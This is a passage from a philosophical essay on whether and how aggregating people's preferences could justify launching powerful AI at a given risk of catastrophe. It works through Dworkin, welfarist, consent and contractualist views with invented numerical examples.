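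Hart made the same criticism in general terms. People may want to suppress free speech because they think it threatens their own prosperity or safety, and a right that guards only against external preferences would not stop them. He thought some liberties are too precious to depend on how many people favour them, however fairly their preferences are counted. He also found it odd that, on Dworkin's account, people would have fewer rights as their neighbours became more tolerant. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* raises the opposite worry, that Dworkin's argument would create so many rights that the idea of a right would become trivial.

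Dworkin replied that he was working out which rights should accompany utilitarianism if a society accepts it. He doubted that any familiar form of utilitarianism would prove the best political theory, and he allowed that there may be rights every defensible theory must include. He is therefore not committed to the view that a launch is justified whenever the sum of self-regarding preferences favours it. Excluding external preferences makes the sum fairer, but someone who accepts the exclusion can still deny that the sum should settle the matter.

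In the essay on pornography he also proposed a more flexible way to deal with mixed motives. People who object to indecent posters may dislike the sight of them, disapprove of those who enjoy them, or both. Dworkin thought that even more information wouldn't let us fully separate these motives, because our vocabulary for describing them is too coarse. If officials disregarded every mixed objection, they would be unfair to people who care about their own surroundings. He therefore allowed restrictions on public display as long as they did no serious damage to people who wanted pornography. Those people might, for example, have to travel to another part of town. The compromise works because they have little to lose. With AI, a launch could kill Cal and a refusal could deprive Ann of her only chance of a cure, so an aggregator can't settle doubtful cases by choosing the option that would do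 little harm if it were wrong.

### Four supporters of a launch

Imagine four people who would all accept a 45% risk of catastrophe. The first is a dying patient with the same stakes as Ann. The second is the founder of an AI company, who wants to be remembered for building superintelligence. The third believes that machines are humanity's rightful successors and would be consoled if they survived a launch that killed everybody. The fourth is a parent who hopes that AI will save a sick child. The third and fourth have the same self-regarding stakes as Ben. The numbers in the table are invented.

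| | Gain and loss, everything counted | Threshold | Gain and loss, external preferences removed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying patient | 9 and 1 | 90% | 9 and 1 | 90% |
| Founder | 14 and 6 | 70% | 14 and 6 | 70% |
| Believer in machine successors | 2 and 2 | 50% | 2 and 8 | 20% |
| Parent | 12 and 8 | 60% | 2 and 8 | 20% |

Only the patient and the founder still support the launch after external preferences are excluded. Even the patient's wish to live, which looks like the simplest case, may not be purely personal, since many people want to live partly to look after somebody else. Dworkin held that a wish to have less of something so that others can have more is parasitic on an external preference and shouldn't count. Applied strictly, the same rule would exclude part of the patient's wish to live.

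Chang argues that this goes too far, because it would require an aggregator to ignore the satisfaction that environmentalists get from recycling, and even to welcome policies that made them recycle less. He would count moral convictions when they shape what people want for their own lives, and exclude them only when they concern how others should live or what others should get. Under this more sensible rule, the patient's wish to live counts in full, whatever the reason.

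The founder's case depends on what counts as a good. Fame is something the founder gets, but it consists of what other people think. The entry *Preference* in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy reports that critics doubt whether anyone can draw a clear line between personal and external preferences. Chang notes that Dworkin never specified what a "good" is. If it includes the satisfaction of any wish, every external preference becomes personal. Chang suggests that Dworkin may need to restrict it to a person's own sensory or physical experiences. The pleasure of applause would then count for the founder, but a place in the history books after death would not. If posthumous fame makes up 12 of the founder's gain of 14, removing it would lower the threshold from 70% to 25%.

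The believer in machine successors has an external preference on any reading, because it concerns who should inherit the world. If the believer thinks that human interests matter less than those of machines, Dworkin's second argument also applies, because the view denies people equal weight. If the believer thinks that machines would have interests that should count equally with ours, the view is compatible with utilitarianism, and only the first argument excludes it. In either case, the believer may still try to persuade officials that the view is true. The officials would then have to judge it on its merits, regardless of how many people hold it. A believer who hopes to survive by becoming a machine also has a personal preference, which would count.

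Many readers will find the parent's case the hardest to accept, because Dworkin's rule counts the founder's vanity in full but leaves out most of what the parent cares about. The child's recovery adds 10 units to the parent's gain. If 4 of those units come from the personal part of the parent's hope, such as the wish for the child's company, the parent's threshold is about 43%, just below the risk in question. Few parents could say how much of their hope is personal, and many would find the question absurd.

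Under the exclusion, the child's own interest in being cured still counts as fully as the patient's. The exclusion also does not imply that ambition is better than love. In his reply to readers of The New York Review of Books, Dworkin wrote that it could be perfectly rational to give medicine to a favourite child who needs it less, but that this would not treat the two children as equals. Counting parents' love when adding up preferences creates the same problem on a larger scale. If two children have the same disease and one is an orphan, the other child's recovery will count for more.

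## The welfarist view: count everything people care about

Welfarists think that how good an outcome is depends only on the utility of each person in it. Utilitarians add the utilities up, while other welfarists give more weight to people who are badly off. As Sen and Williams point out, the view limits the information that can be used in aggregation to people's utilities, so it makes no difference where the utility came from. Welfarists therefore think that a rule which counts a founder's vanity but leaves out a parent's love measures the wrong thing.

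In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2001), Harvard law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that we should assess a legal policy only by how it affects individuals' welfare. They count whatever a person cares about as part of welfare, even a taste for fair treatment. If a citizen resents a company for gambling with her life, her resentment counts along with her fear of dying.

The case for counting everything starts, like Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, from the idea that people are the judges of what matters to them, and much of what matters to them concerns other people. A mother imagining the worst that could happen to her will probably think of her children's deaths before her own. An estimate of her loss that leaves out her children misrepresents what she cares about. Hart called this undercounting. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto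 Principle*, ask who would choose which preferences to exclude, and on what grounds. Any answer seems to replace the mother's values with the planner's.

They also argue that the excluded class is much larger than it looks. Taken literally, it covers the enjoyment of opera, sport, conversation and companionship, all of which involve preferences about other people. Chang reports their example of two opera singers, one who performs for the fee and another who performs only because she also loves pleasing an audience. If the second singer's enjoyment of pleasing others doesn't count, a planner should conclude that she ought to stay at home.

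Excluding a preference can even help the person who holds it. Suppose a society ignores the pleasure a sadist takes in cruelty when it measures his welfare. He then appears worse off than he is, so a society that favours the badly off will give him more money, some of which he may spend on being cruel. Kaplow and Shavell would rather count every preference and ask which ones cause harm and what policy could do about it. They add that some hostile feelings are useful, since the fear of other people's disapproval often keeps us from behaving badly.

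### Hostile majorities

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the kind of case that leads people to adopt filters. A majority is so prejudiced against a small minority that it finds "even the knowledge of [the minority's] presence" very disagreeable. If the majority is large enough and its disgust strong enough, the sum of utilities may favour removing the minority. Williams asked whether the discomfort of prejudiced people should count at all, and suggested ignoring any discomfort that comes only from views that are irrational by utilitarian standards.

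In Sen's example, one person has a utility of 4 and a second, richer person has 10. A government taxes the second to help the first, and their utilities become 7 and 8. In another version, the government instead lets the first person torture the second, and the sadist's pleasure and the victim's pain also produce utilities of 7 and 8. A welfarist must rank the two outcomes equally, and one who adds up utilities must rank both above the starting point. Sen concluded that anyone aggregating utilities needs to know where they come from as well as how large they are.

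Hare gave the utilitarian reply in "Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism", which Sen and Williams included in their collection. On his account, someone making a moral judgement should imagine being in each affected person's position, with that person's desires, and give everyone's desires equal weight. Ideals are a kind of desire, so a Nazi's ideals count too. Hare accepted that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh all their suffering, it ought to be satisfied. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong.

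He said much the same about sadists. A victim usually suffers more than the torturer enjoys, the torturer can often find a substitute or a cure, and permitting torture has enormous side effects. Sen's example excludes all these considerations by stipulation. Hare thought our horror at such an example was a poor guide, because we learn our everyday moral principles for use under stress in situations we are likely to meet. He thought we should judge strange cases by slower reasoning with full knowledge of the facts, and he believed this reasoning was utilitarian.

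Hare's reply concerns the strength of hostile desires, so it does little to answer Harsanyi's point that a large enough number of weak ones can have the same effect. Chang adds that people who reason more slowly might still conclude that the source of a desire matters. He also gives more ordinary cases, such as xenophobia as a reason for trade barriers. Prejudice that falls short of fanaticism can also tip a close custody decision. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not take a child from a divorced mother on the ground that she had married a man of another race.

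In the AI gamble, Ben's hatred of a neighbouring nation raised the threshold for himself, Ann and Cal from 40% to 48%, but that calculation left out the neighbours. If it includes one neighbour with the same stakes as Cal, the threshold is 32.5% without Ben's hatred and about 37% with it. With a hundred such neighbours, his hatred adds only about 0.05 percentage points. Counting the victims therefore makes one man's malice almost irrelevant, as Hare expected, but his defence doesn't work when haters are as numerous as the people they hate.

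Kaplow and Shavell also reply that thwarting hostile preferences may change them, so that tolerance raises welfare in the long run. Chang objects that genocide would be wrong even if the majority's hatred could never change. Most people would agree with him, and a welfarist has to treat this conviction as a useful habit of mind that can be mistaken in rare cases. This is a real weakness of the view, but it comes from counting malicious preferences, and we can exclude those while still counting a mother's love for her children.

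### Sen's liberal paradox

The welfarists' strongest argument against filters relies on the Pareto principle, the principle that society should rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. Any rule under which social welfare rises with each person's utility satisfies this principle. Sen showed in 1970 that a rule protecting individual liberty can violate it.

His example has two people, a prude and a lewd man, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude doesn't want to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would rather have the prude read it and be embarrassed.

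| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the right to decide what he himself reads. Then it is better for nobody to read the book than for the prude to read it, because the prude doesn't want to. It is better still for the lewd man to read it, because he does want to. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so by the Pareto principle it is better for the prude to read it. The ranking is therefore circular, and every option is worse than some other.

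Sen concluded that the Pareto principle can't hold in every case. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave rights complete priority, so that society ranks only the options left after people exercise their rights. Another philosopher, Allan Gibbard, proposed letting people waive their rights. The prude could then agree to read the book if the lewd man promised not to. Sen replied that such a contract would be hard to enforce, and that people who believe in minding their own business might refuse to sign it. Chang answers that if either man refuses on principle, the two don't unanimously prefer the trade after all.

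An aggregator who counts only personal preferences would give the book to the lewd man, even though both men would want to reverse that decision. Still, many readers will side with the aggregator, because the two men agree only out of a wish to meddle. The objection to filtering preferences is harder to dismiss when the agreement comes from a concern that most people admire.

### A launch that everyone opposes

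Suppose that everyone in a society has the same stakes in an AI launch. Success would be worth 6 to each person and a catastrophe would cost each of them 4 in their own life. Everyone also cares about future generations, and would lose a further 20 if humanity came to an end. The probability of catastrophe is 30%. Counting only self-regarding stakes, the launch is worth

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = +3

to each person. Counting everything, it is worth

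0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × (4 + 20) = −3.

An aggregator who counts only self-regarding stakes will launch even though everyone in the society opposes it. The same happens at any risk between 20%, the threshold when everything people care about counts, and 60%, the threshold when only self-regarding stakes count.

Everyone in this society wants the same thing, so nobody needs the protection that Dworkin's filter offers. Dworkin would still let them vote against the launch, and an aggregator who counted future people's own interests might decide against it too. But neither point shows that the sum of the living citizens' self-regarding preferences is a good guide to what is good for them. Harsanyi's 1977 filter would prevent the launch only if the citizens' concern were a personal attachment to their descendants or their species rather than an impartial moral judgement.

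Kaplow and Shavell argue that whenever everyone is in the same position, a policy that raises total well-being must raise each person's by the same amount. So if a principle other than raising total well-being changes the decision, it makes everyone worse off. They think these symmetric cases matter because many moral tests, including the Golden Rule, require us to judge principles without favouring our own position.

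A critic might object to the words "worse off". Sen distinguished sympathy, where people are unhappy because someone else suffers, from commitment, where people care about something whether or not it affects their own happiness. If a catastrophe killed everybody at once, nobody would be left to grieve for future generations. Setting aside any dread beforehand, people who measured welfare by happiness alone might put each person's loss at 4 and approve the launch. So the example counts against filtering only if people's preferences matter even when satisfying them doesn't make anyone happier. Kaplow and Shavell accept this, and so did Harsanyi.

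### Chang's compromise

Chang tries to keep both the filter and the Pareto principle by extending Gibbard's idea of rights that people can waive. The aggregator first finds the option that is best when only personal preferences count. Everyone has a right to that option, but they can waive it by unanimous agreement. If everyone prefers certain alternatives to it, the aggregator uses the filter again to choose among them. The process repeats until no change would have unanimous support.

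In the example, the aggregator first selects the launch, then cancels it because everyone would prefer that. Chang argues that this exception follows from the filter's purpose. The filter exists so that nobody has to make a sacrifice merely to satisfy other people's external preferences, and nobody makes that sacrifice when everyone agrees.

But the exception almost never applies. Suppose one person in a society of eight billion cares nothing for future generations, and the launch is worth +3 to her and −3 to everyone else. Because she favours it, there is no unanimous preference, and the aggregator selects the launch against the wishes of 7,999,999,999 people. Chang expects that at least one person will almost always prefer the filtered choice, so his rule will nearly always produce the same result as the filter alone. He regards this as a practical convenience, but for a gamble on extinction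 it means the exception protects hardly anybody.

He also suggests a wider exception for any alternative that would raise total welfare, with everything counted, and has the support of everyone whose personal preferences it would set back. This would remove some vetoes. The believer in machine successors, whose own stakes are a gain of 2 and a loss of 8, favours a launch at a 30% risk only because machines might inherit the world. Cancelling the launch would better satisfy his personal preferences, so he could no longer block the cancellation. The woman who cares nothing for future generations still could, because cancelling would leave her worse off by 3.

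Kaplow and Shavell illustrate a similar complaint with Bill, the richest person in a society where everyone else is close to starvation. A reform would greatly help the others, but Bill can veto it because it would cost him a cent and trivially violate one of his rights. In his rejoinder, *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), Chang answers that no reasonable theory of fairness would entitle Bill to the starvation of others. That answer doesn't help in the AI case, because the filter Chang proposes selects the launch, which gives the lone supporter a right to it.

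### The price in continuity and independence

Chang's rule also lacks two properties that a simple sum of utilities has. One is continuity, which requires that a small enough change in what people have makes only a small change in how good society judges the outcome to be. Suppose the lone supporter starts to care about future generations. At a 30% risk, she changes sides when their loss would lower her utility by more than 10 units. As her concern rises from just below 10 to just above it, the rule switches from favouring the launch to favouring cancellation, although the launch leads by 24 billion units on self-regarding stakes. In a simple sum, such a small change could reverse the ranking only if the two options were almost equal.

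Kaplow and Shavell use continuity to prove that the conflict with the Pareto principle extends beyond symmetric cases. They compare two policies that leave everyone equally well off, one of them fairer than the other. Anyone who gives fairness independent weight will prefer the fairer policy. Suppose the less fair policy also saves each person a penny. If a penny is too little to outweigh the unfairness, they will still prefer the fairer policy, although everyone would be better off under the other. Chang avoids the conflict by favoring the policy that saves everyone a penny, however unfair it is. Kaplow and Shavell think this gives fairness only trivial weight. Chang replies that the penny takes priority only because everyone entitled to fair treatment has agreed to give it up.

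The other missing property is independence, which means that the ranking of two options should not depend on whether a third is available. Suppose the only copy of the book is in a language the lewd man can't read. The choice is between the prude reading it and nobody reading it, and the filter ranks nobody reading it higher. If the lewd man finds a dictionary, he could read the book himself. Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so the prude reading it now ranks first. Adding the third option has reversed the order of the original two, even though the lewd man never uses the dictionary.

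Kaplow and Shavell call this "absurd". They warn that people might spend money making an option feasible just to change the choice between two others. For example, an AI company might prepare a system it never expected to launch. Chang replies that waivable rights work this way. The prude gives up his right because of what the lewd man could otherwise do, and the dictionary changes what the lewd man could do. This is a fair answer to the charge of absurdity, but people could still manipulate the choice.

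### Doctor Fischer's bomb party

Gibbard and Chang both assume that people may bargain away their protections. The political theorist Brian Barry defended that freedom in a 1986 essay, "Lady Chatterley's Lover and Doctor Fischer's Bomb Party". The party comes from a novel by Graham Greene. According to The New York Review of Books, its rich guests draw from six crackers. Five contain cheques for two million francs, which none of the guests really needs, and the sixth contains an explosive that will probably kill whoever pulls it. If the explosion is certain to be fatal, a guest who accepts the one-in-six risk must value what he would lose by dying at no more than five times as much as the cheque.

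Barry denied that liberalism forbids people to trade their rights. In a passage Chang quotes, he wrote that it protects a personal sphere "against unwanted interference, not against use in trading with others". On that principle, guests are allowed to risk their own lives for money, however greedy they seem, but it doesn't follow that they ought to. Sen complained that Barry had considered only whether people are allowed to make such bargains, when the real issue is whether they would want to. Chang suggests reading Barry as saying that liberalism doesn't settle whether they should.

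Barry's position also gives limited support to counting everything people care about. He thought a utilitarian would be "rather eccentric" to count another person's judgement about social welfare when forming his own. That objection applies to a woman's opinion that an AI launch would be wrong. One could accept it and still count her dread of losing her children, because the dread is not a judgement about social welfare.

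The bomb at the party threatens only the guest who pulls the cracker, and anyone can decline to play. If the cracker could also kill everyone in the town, Barry's principle would not entitle a guest to pull it, because the townspeople would not have agreed to the danger. A welfarist who adds up utilities would let the guest pull it if the expected gains outweighed the expected losses, no matter who received the gains.

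## The consent view: adding up preferences cannot license the risk

The guest whose cracker could kill a whole town may have a good motive, such as wanting the cheque to pay for his daughter's operation. Consent theorists think he still has no right to pull the cracker, because imposing a risk on others is wrong whatever the motive. On their view, no total of satisfied preferences can make up for that wrong.

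Filtering preferences doesn't prevent this wrong, because Ann's wish to be cured passes both Harsanyi's filter and Dworkin's. Suppose launching powerful AI carries a 35% risk of catastrophe and the aggregator counts only self-regarding stakes.

| | Expected gain (65% of B) | Expected loss (35% of D) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5.85 | 0.35 | +5.5 |
| Ben | 1.3 | 2.8 | −1.5 |
| Cal | 0.65 | 3.15 | −2.5 |
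| Sum | 7.8 | 6.3 | +1.5 |

The launch goes ahead because the total is +1.5, even though Ben and Cal would both refuse it. Ann favours it because she wants to live, which is a respectable motive.

### A right against risk

The obvious way to protect Cal is to give him a right that others not endanger him. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) uses the name "Risk Thesis" for the claim that everyone has such a right. Many philosophers had rejected this claim because it implies that people constantly violate one another's rights. For example, someone out for a drive may impose a one-in-a-million risk of death on a person who lives beside the road.

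McCarthy answers that rights are not absolute. Suppose you are on holiday and a neighbour needs a little of your medicine, of which you have plenty, to stay alive. The neighbour may take it but then owes you compensation. The neighbour may not take it just for a little pleasure, or if you need it to save your own life. Following the philosopher Judith Thomson, McCarthy concludes that a person may infringe a right if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right's holder.

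The burden of a risk is the harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing ten units is as heavy a burden as the certainty of losing one. The pleasure of a drive justifies a one-in-a-million risk. Speeding usually needs a better reason, such as getting a critically injured person to hospital. McCarthy thinks that in normal circumstances no amount of good would justify exposing people to high levels of radiation without their consent.

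At a 35% risk, a launch places a burden of 2.8 on Ben and 3.15 on Cal. Ann's expected gain of 5.5 is larger than either burden but smaller than the two together. McCarthy says the good must exceed the burden, probably by a wide margin, but he doesn't fix the ratio. He also thinks small burdens on many people can combine into a strong objection. If a man may not dump a chemical in a pond because it would give one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, he also may not pour it into a river where it would give each of a million people a 1 in 1,000,000 risk.

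McCarthy's theory is therefore closer to adding up people's interests than the word "right" suggests. Cal is protected by the judgement that some burdens are too heavy for any benefit to justify. If any burden is that heavy, a 35% chance of death surely is.

McCarthy also holds that people should normally ask permission before they infringe a right, unless asking would be unduly onerous. A motorist can't ask everyone he might hit, because he can't find out in advance who they are. AI developers do know who is at risk, since a catastrophe could kill everybody. Nobody can interview eight billion people, but governments can hold votes. A national vote would still leave out children and foreigners, and the people who were outvoted would not have consented.

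Compensation is harder to arrange for AI risks than for ordinary ones. McCarthy argues that people who impose small risks need not pay everyone they endanger if they guarantee full compensation to anyone who is harmed, because then nobody is worse off for having borne the risk. Such a guarantee is worthless against extinction, because nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it.

A developer would have to compensate people in advance, or promise them more if the launch succeeds. At a 35% risk, Ben would accept if success brought him about 4.3 units instead of 2, and Cal would if it brought him about 4.8 instead of 1. If Ann could transfer the difference to them, she would keep nearly 3 of her 9 units, and all three would agree to the launch. But Ann's gain is mostly her recovery, which she can't share.

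### The paralysis objection

A simpler way to protect Cal would be to require everyone's actual consent. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why this won't work as a general rule. You could forbid anyone to drive in your town, and your neighbours could forbid you to heat your house with coal, because both activities endanger other people. The paralysis objection is that everybody would block everybody else, producing "a society of stalemates".

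One response is to disregard risks below some threshold. The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that believers in rights could justify any particular threshold, since they think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines this response and the view that rights are not absolute but infringing them creates a duty to compensate. It finds significant practical problems with each and concludes that the objection seems fatal to a right against risk unless somebody can justify a threshold.

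That is a serious problem for a general theory, but less of one for AI. Hansson notes that regulators and others commonly propose disregarding risks of death below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and that proposed limits above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He presents these figures as what people accept, not as objective limits. Still, a 10% risk is a thousand times higher than 1 in 10,000, so consent theorists can object to it without knowing exactly where the limit lies.

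Another response is to ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. Harsanyi's impartial chooser, who has an equal chance of being Ann, Ben or Cal, would favour the launch at a 35% risk, with an expected gain of 0.5. But Hansson points out that people in those conditions might follow different rules for decisions under risk, and nobody has shown that they would agree. If they all followed the same rule, that rule would settle the matter and their agreement would add nothing.

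In his own proposal, Hansson starts with a right not to be exposed to risk and asks when other considerations override it. A larger benefit to somebody else is not enough, because that standard would allow a factory to poison its neighbours for the good of the rest of the country. But we can't require every risky act to benefit each person it endangers, because that would forbid a stranger's drive across Stockholm, which does nothing for the pedestrians he might hit.

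The pedestrians benefit from a system in which they may drive too. People can also exchange different risks. You may live near a factory whose products you never use, while using the products of a distant factory whose neighbours buy from the one near you. Hansson adds that the system must be fair, because otherwise a protected upper class could leave all the dangerous work to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Under his final rule, we may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits them.

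### Comparing AI with traffic

Traffic is a reciprocal risk because drivers endanger one another on roughly equal terms. AI developers would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, which makes their position fairer than that of a factory owner who lives upwind of his own smoke. But only a few companies can impose the risk, and nothing Cal does exposes the developers to a comparable danger.

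The risks also differ in size. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is over 100,000 times the risk that McCarthy's Sunday driver imposes. Traffic risks also recur. Hansson imagines a region where a seat belt law would reduce expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300. With so many accidents, the authorities can be fairly sure the law will save about 100 lives a year. People who lose from one such rule can expect to gain from others. Hansson observes that some dangers, such as nuclear war, are so extreme that no number of other decisions could average them out. Extinction is plainly such a danger. Such dangers undermine the usual long-run argument for maximising expected utility, though not Harsanyi's, which relies on axioms of rational choice.

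A launch could still satisfy Hansson's rule if the risk were low enough. At a 5% risk, the expected gains would be 8.5 for Ann, 1.5 for Ben and 0.5 for Cal. Cal's share is small, but it isn't necessarily unfair, because Ann starts out much worse off. At a 35% risk, only Ann would have an expected gain.

A supporter of the launch might reply that Cal already belongs to a much larger system of technological risk-taking. He uses medicines that other people risked their health to test, and he is probably far better off than he would be without modern technology. But if past benefits count, they could justify almost any new danger. Hansson says his rule is preliminary and needs further specification. A sensible refinement would compare the system with and without the launch. On that comparison, Cal loses 2.5 at a 35% risk.

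Hansson's rule also depends on what counts as a benefit to someone. In the society described earlier, a launch is worth +3 to each person on self-regarding stakes but −3 once their concern for future generations counts. If benefits include only what happens in a person's own life, the rule would permit a launch that nobody wants. Requiring actual consent would prevent this, because people can withhold consent for any reason, including fear for their grandchildren. Consent theorists can therefore avoid deciding which preferences to count only by requiring actual consent, which revives the paralysis objection.

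### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists hold that the rules we live by must be justifiable to each person. They usually test a rule by comparing one individual's complaint against it with another's complaint against the alternative, without adding complaints together. As Thoma (2022) explains in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, some contractualists, including Johann Frick, apply this test ex ante, to the prospects each person has before anyone knows how things will turn out. Others apply it ex post, to what actually happens to people.

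Suppose a vaccine spares every child a month of serious illness but kills one child in a million. Before anyone knows which child will die (ex ante), we can justify the vaccine to each child, because a month of serious illness is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death. Once the outcome is known (ex post), the child who dies has a far stronger complaint than any child who would have been ill for a month. If that complaint were decisive, it would rule out many ordinary public policies.

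The ex ante test has its own difficulty, because its verdict can depend on whether we know who will be harmed. If doctors learned which child the vaccine would kill, we could no longer justify the vaccine to that child, even though the number of deaths would be the same. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that ex ante views give moral significance to irrelevant information about people's identity. His alternative considers both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under.

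The contractualist test doesn't guarantee that Cal will be protected. At a 35% risk, Cal's ex ante complaint against the launch is 2.5 and Ben's is 1.5. Ann's complaint against a refusal is 5.5, the strongest of the three, so it prevails without adding any complaints together. If we ignore the probabilities and consider only the worst outcome for each person, Cal could lose 9 and Ann could miss a gain of 9, so their complaints are equal. To protect Cal, a contractualist has to say that a complaint against someone who endangers you counts for more than a complaint of the same size against someone who fails to cure you.

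### Whose attitude to risk?

The figures for Ann, Ben and Cal already reflect how much each of them dislikes risk. Some decision theorists prefer to represent attitudes to risk separately, because two rational people can value outcomes the same way and still choose different gambles. Thoma imagines a patient choosing between a treatment that is certain to shorten their life by two years and another with a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen. The second has a smaller expected loss, 1.8 years, but a cautious patient could reasonably choose the first.

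The philosopher Lara Buchak represents this caution with a function, r, that adjusts the weight of the better outcomes. For a launch with two possible results, her formula gives

value = −D + r(1 − p)(B + D).

If r leaves the probability of success unchanged, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might square the probability, so that a 90% chance of success gets a weight of 81%. If the figures for B and D measured only how much people value the outcomes, squaring would lower Ann's threshold from 90% to about 68%, Ben's from 20% to 11% and Cal's from 10% to 5%. Anyone aggregating these preferences therefore needs to know whose r to use.

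In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak imagines an acquaintance with a hurt shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, whereas ice would help little but do no harm. You might choose heat for yourself. But Buchak thinks you should choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, because you can't subject him to a risk he might not take. In such cases, she recommends the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If you do know the person's attitude, she thinks you should follow it.

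This default seems to count against a launch, since nobody knows how most of the world's people feel about the risk. But Thoma notes that Buchak (2017) doesn't explain why excessive caution should be less open to criticism than excessive boldness. Thoma also reports an argument by Hecht that we may take risks for vulnerable people if a gamble offers them a chance of a minimally decent life. That describes Ann's position well. And when we know Ann's and Cal's attitudes, we can't follow both, because a single decision covers both people.

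Following everyone's attitude to risk can also lead to a worse result overall. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) reports a 2020 argument by the philosopher Simon Blessenohl that anyone combining people's preferences must sometimes choose either an option that everyone likes less than another or one that is sure to turn out worse than another. In an invented example, Dee is cautious, Eli enjoys risk, and a coin toss decides what one of them receives.

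| | Dee receives | Eli receives | Total if heads | Total if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 110 if heads, 10 if tails | 60 | 170 | 70 |
| Plan B | 59 | 109 if heads, 9 if tails | 168 | 68 |

Dee and Eli each get one unit less on average under plan B than under plan A. Both still prefer plan B, Dee because she is glad to escape the gamble and Eli because he is glad to take it on. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the larger share and the smaller share are each one unit lower than under plan A. If it doesn't matter who gets which share, plan B is certain to be worse.

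Applying the same risk attitude to everyone avoids the dilemma, but then Cal's caution no longer gives him special protection. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* offers another solution, based on the complaints individuals could make. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* makes a related criticism of Buchak's own method, arguing that it can recommend some choices that go against everyone's rational preferences and others that guarantee a worse distribution.

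Thoma argues that the case for following other people's attitudes to risk depends on what role those attitudes play. They may be part of what someone ultimately values, so that exposure to a gamble is bad for a cautious person even if it turns out well. Or they may only be a person's way of pursuing other goals, such as a longer life. In that case, someone who takes more risk in pursuit of the same goals may still serve that person's interests. Respect for autonomy might require us to follow the cautious person's attitude anyway, but Thoma doubts this, because a cautious person might be happy for a representative to be more daring.

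Suppose the launch goes ahead at a 35% risk and succeeds, and Cal receives his gain of 1. If his caution was only a way of pursuing his goals, it is hard to say that the launch harmed his interests. Consent theorists would still say that the developers wronged him. McCarthy can agree, because he judges whether an act was permissible by its expected consequences, which a lucky result doesn't change. Thoma suggests that the duty to follow someone's wishes may be stronger when a proxy makes a choice that would normally belong to that person, but an AI company that launches for its own reasons isn't acting as a proxy for Cal or anyone else.

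Stockholm University describes a research project that would make the strength of a person's right against risk depend on their attitude to risk. Cal would then have a stronger right than someone who was untroubled by the same danger. The proposal accounts for individual differences, but it would also give braver people less protection.

A further problem is that an aggregator who is very risk-averse on behalf of future generations might see less reason to prevent extinction, because future people would face risks throughout their lives. Mogensen discusses this argument and denies that respect for other people's attitudes requires such caution when we choose for future generations.

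### The people who die without a launch

Ann could object that nobody asked for her consent either. If Cal's veto prevents the launch, she will probably die of a disease that AI might have cured. Bostrom makes this point more generally. He replies to those who warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people a day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths. He also argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch.

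This is a good reply to anyone who treats refusal as harmless, because letting contented people like Cal veto the launch could lead to many deaths among people who are worse off. But Ann's illness would threaten her even if nobody had tried to build AI, whereas the developers would create the danger to Cal. McCarthy's medicine example suggests that this difference matters. Ann may take Cal's spare medicine to save her life, but not medicine that he needs to save his own. A launch at a 35% risk resembles taking a dose that Cal has a 35% chance of needing.

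Bostrom could answer that Cal will also grow old and die, so he too is a patient in Bostrom's comparison with surgery. But Cal's figures already account for his ageing and death, because they compare a launch with the life he would otherwise have. If he has underestimated the value of a much longer life, his threshold should be higher. A surgeon who thinks so may try to persuade him, but may not operate while he refuses.

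How much protection Cal receives depends on how much worse it is to endanger people than to fail to save them. Let w be the extra weight that the aggregator gives to the net losses of people whom the launch makes worse off. Since B and D add up to 10 for each of the three, a person's expected change at a risk of p is B − 10p. Above 20%, where Ben and Cal both lose, the launch is acceptable if

(9 − 10p) + w(2 − 10p) + w(1 − 10p) ≥ 0.

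Between 10% and 20%, only Cal loses, so w applies to him alone.

| Weight on losses from the launch (w) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1 (endangering and failing to save are equally bad) | 40% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 17.5% |
| Unlimited (Cal has a veto) | 10% |

At a 35% risk, a weight of 1.4 is enough to stop the launch, so one can reject the launch without believing in an absolute right to consent. But with any finite weight, a large enough benefit to others can justify endangering Cal. Only a veto fully expresses the view that no sum can license the risk. McCarthy's theory falls between the extremes for most risks and becomes a veto for the most serious ones.

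Giving extra weight to some people's losses can also lead to more deaths. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% risk of death each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still spare the repairman, to avoid treating one person so unfairly. Anyone who agrees must accept a higher expected death toll for the sake of fairness, which many people would find difficult if the difference ran to millions.

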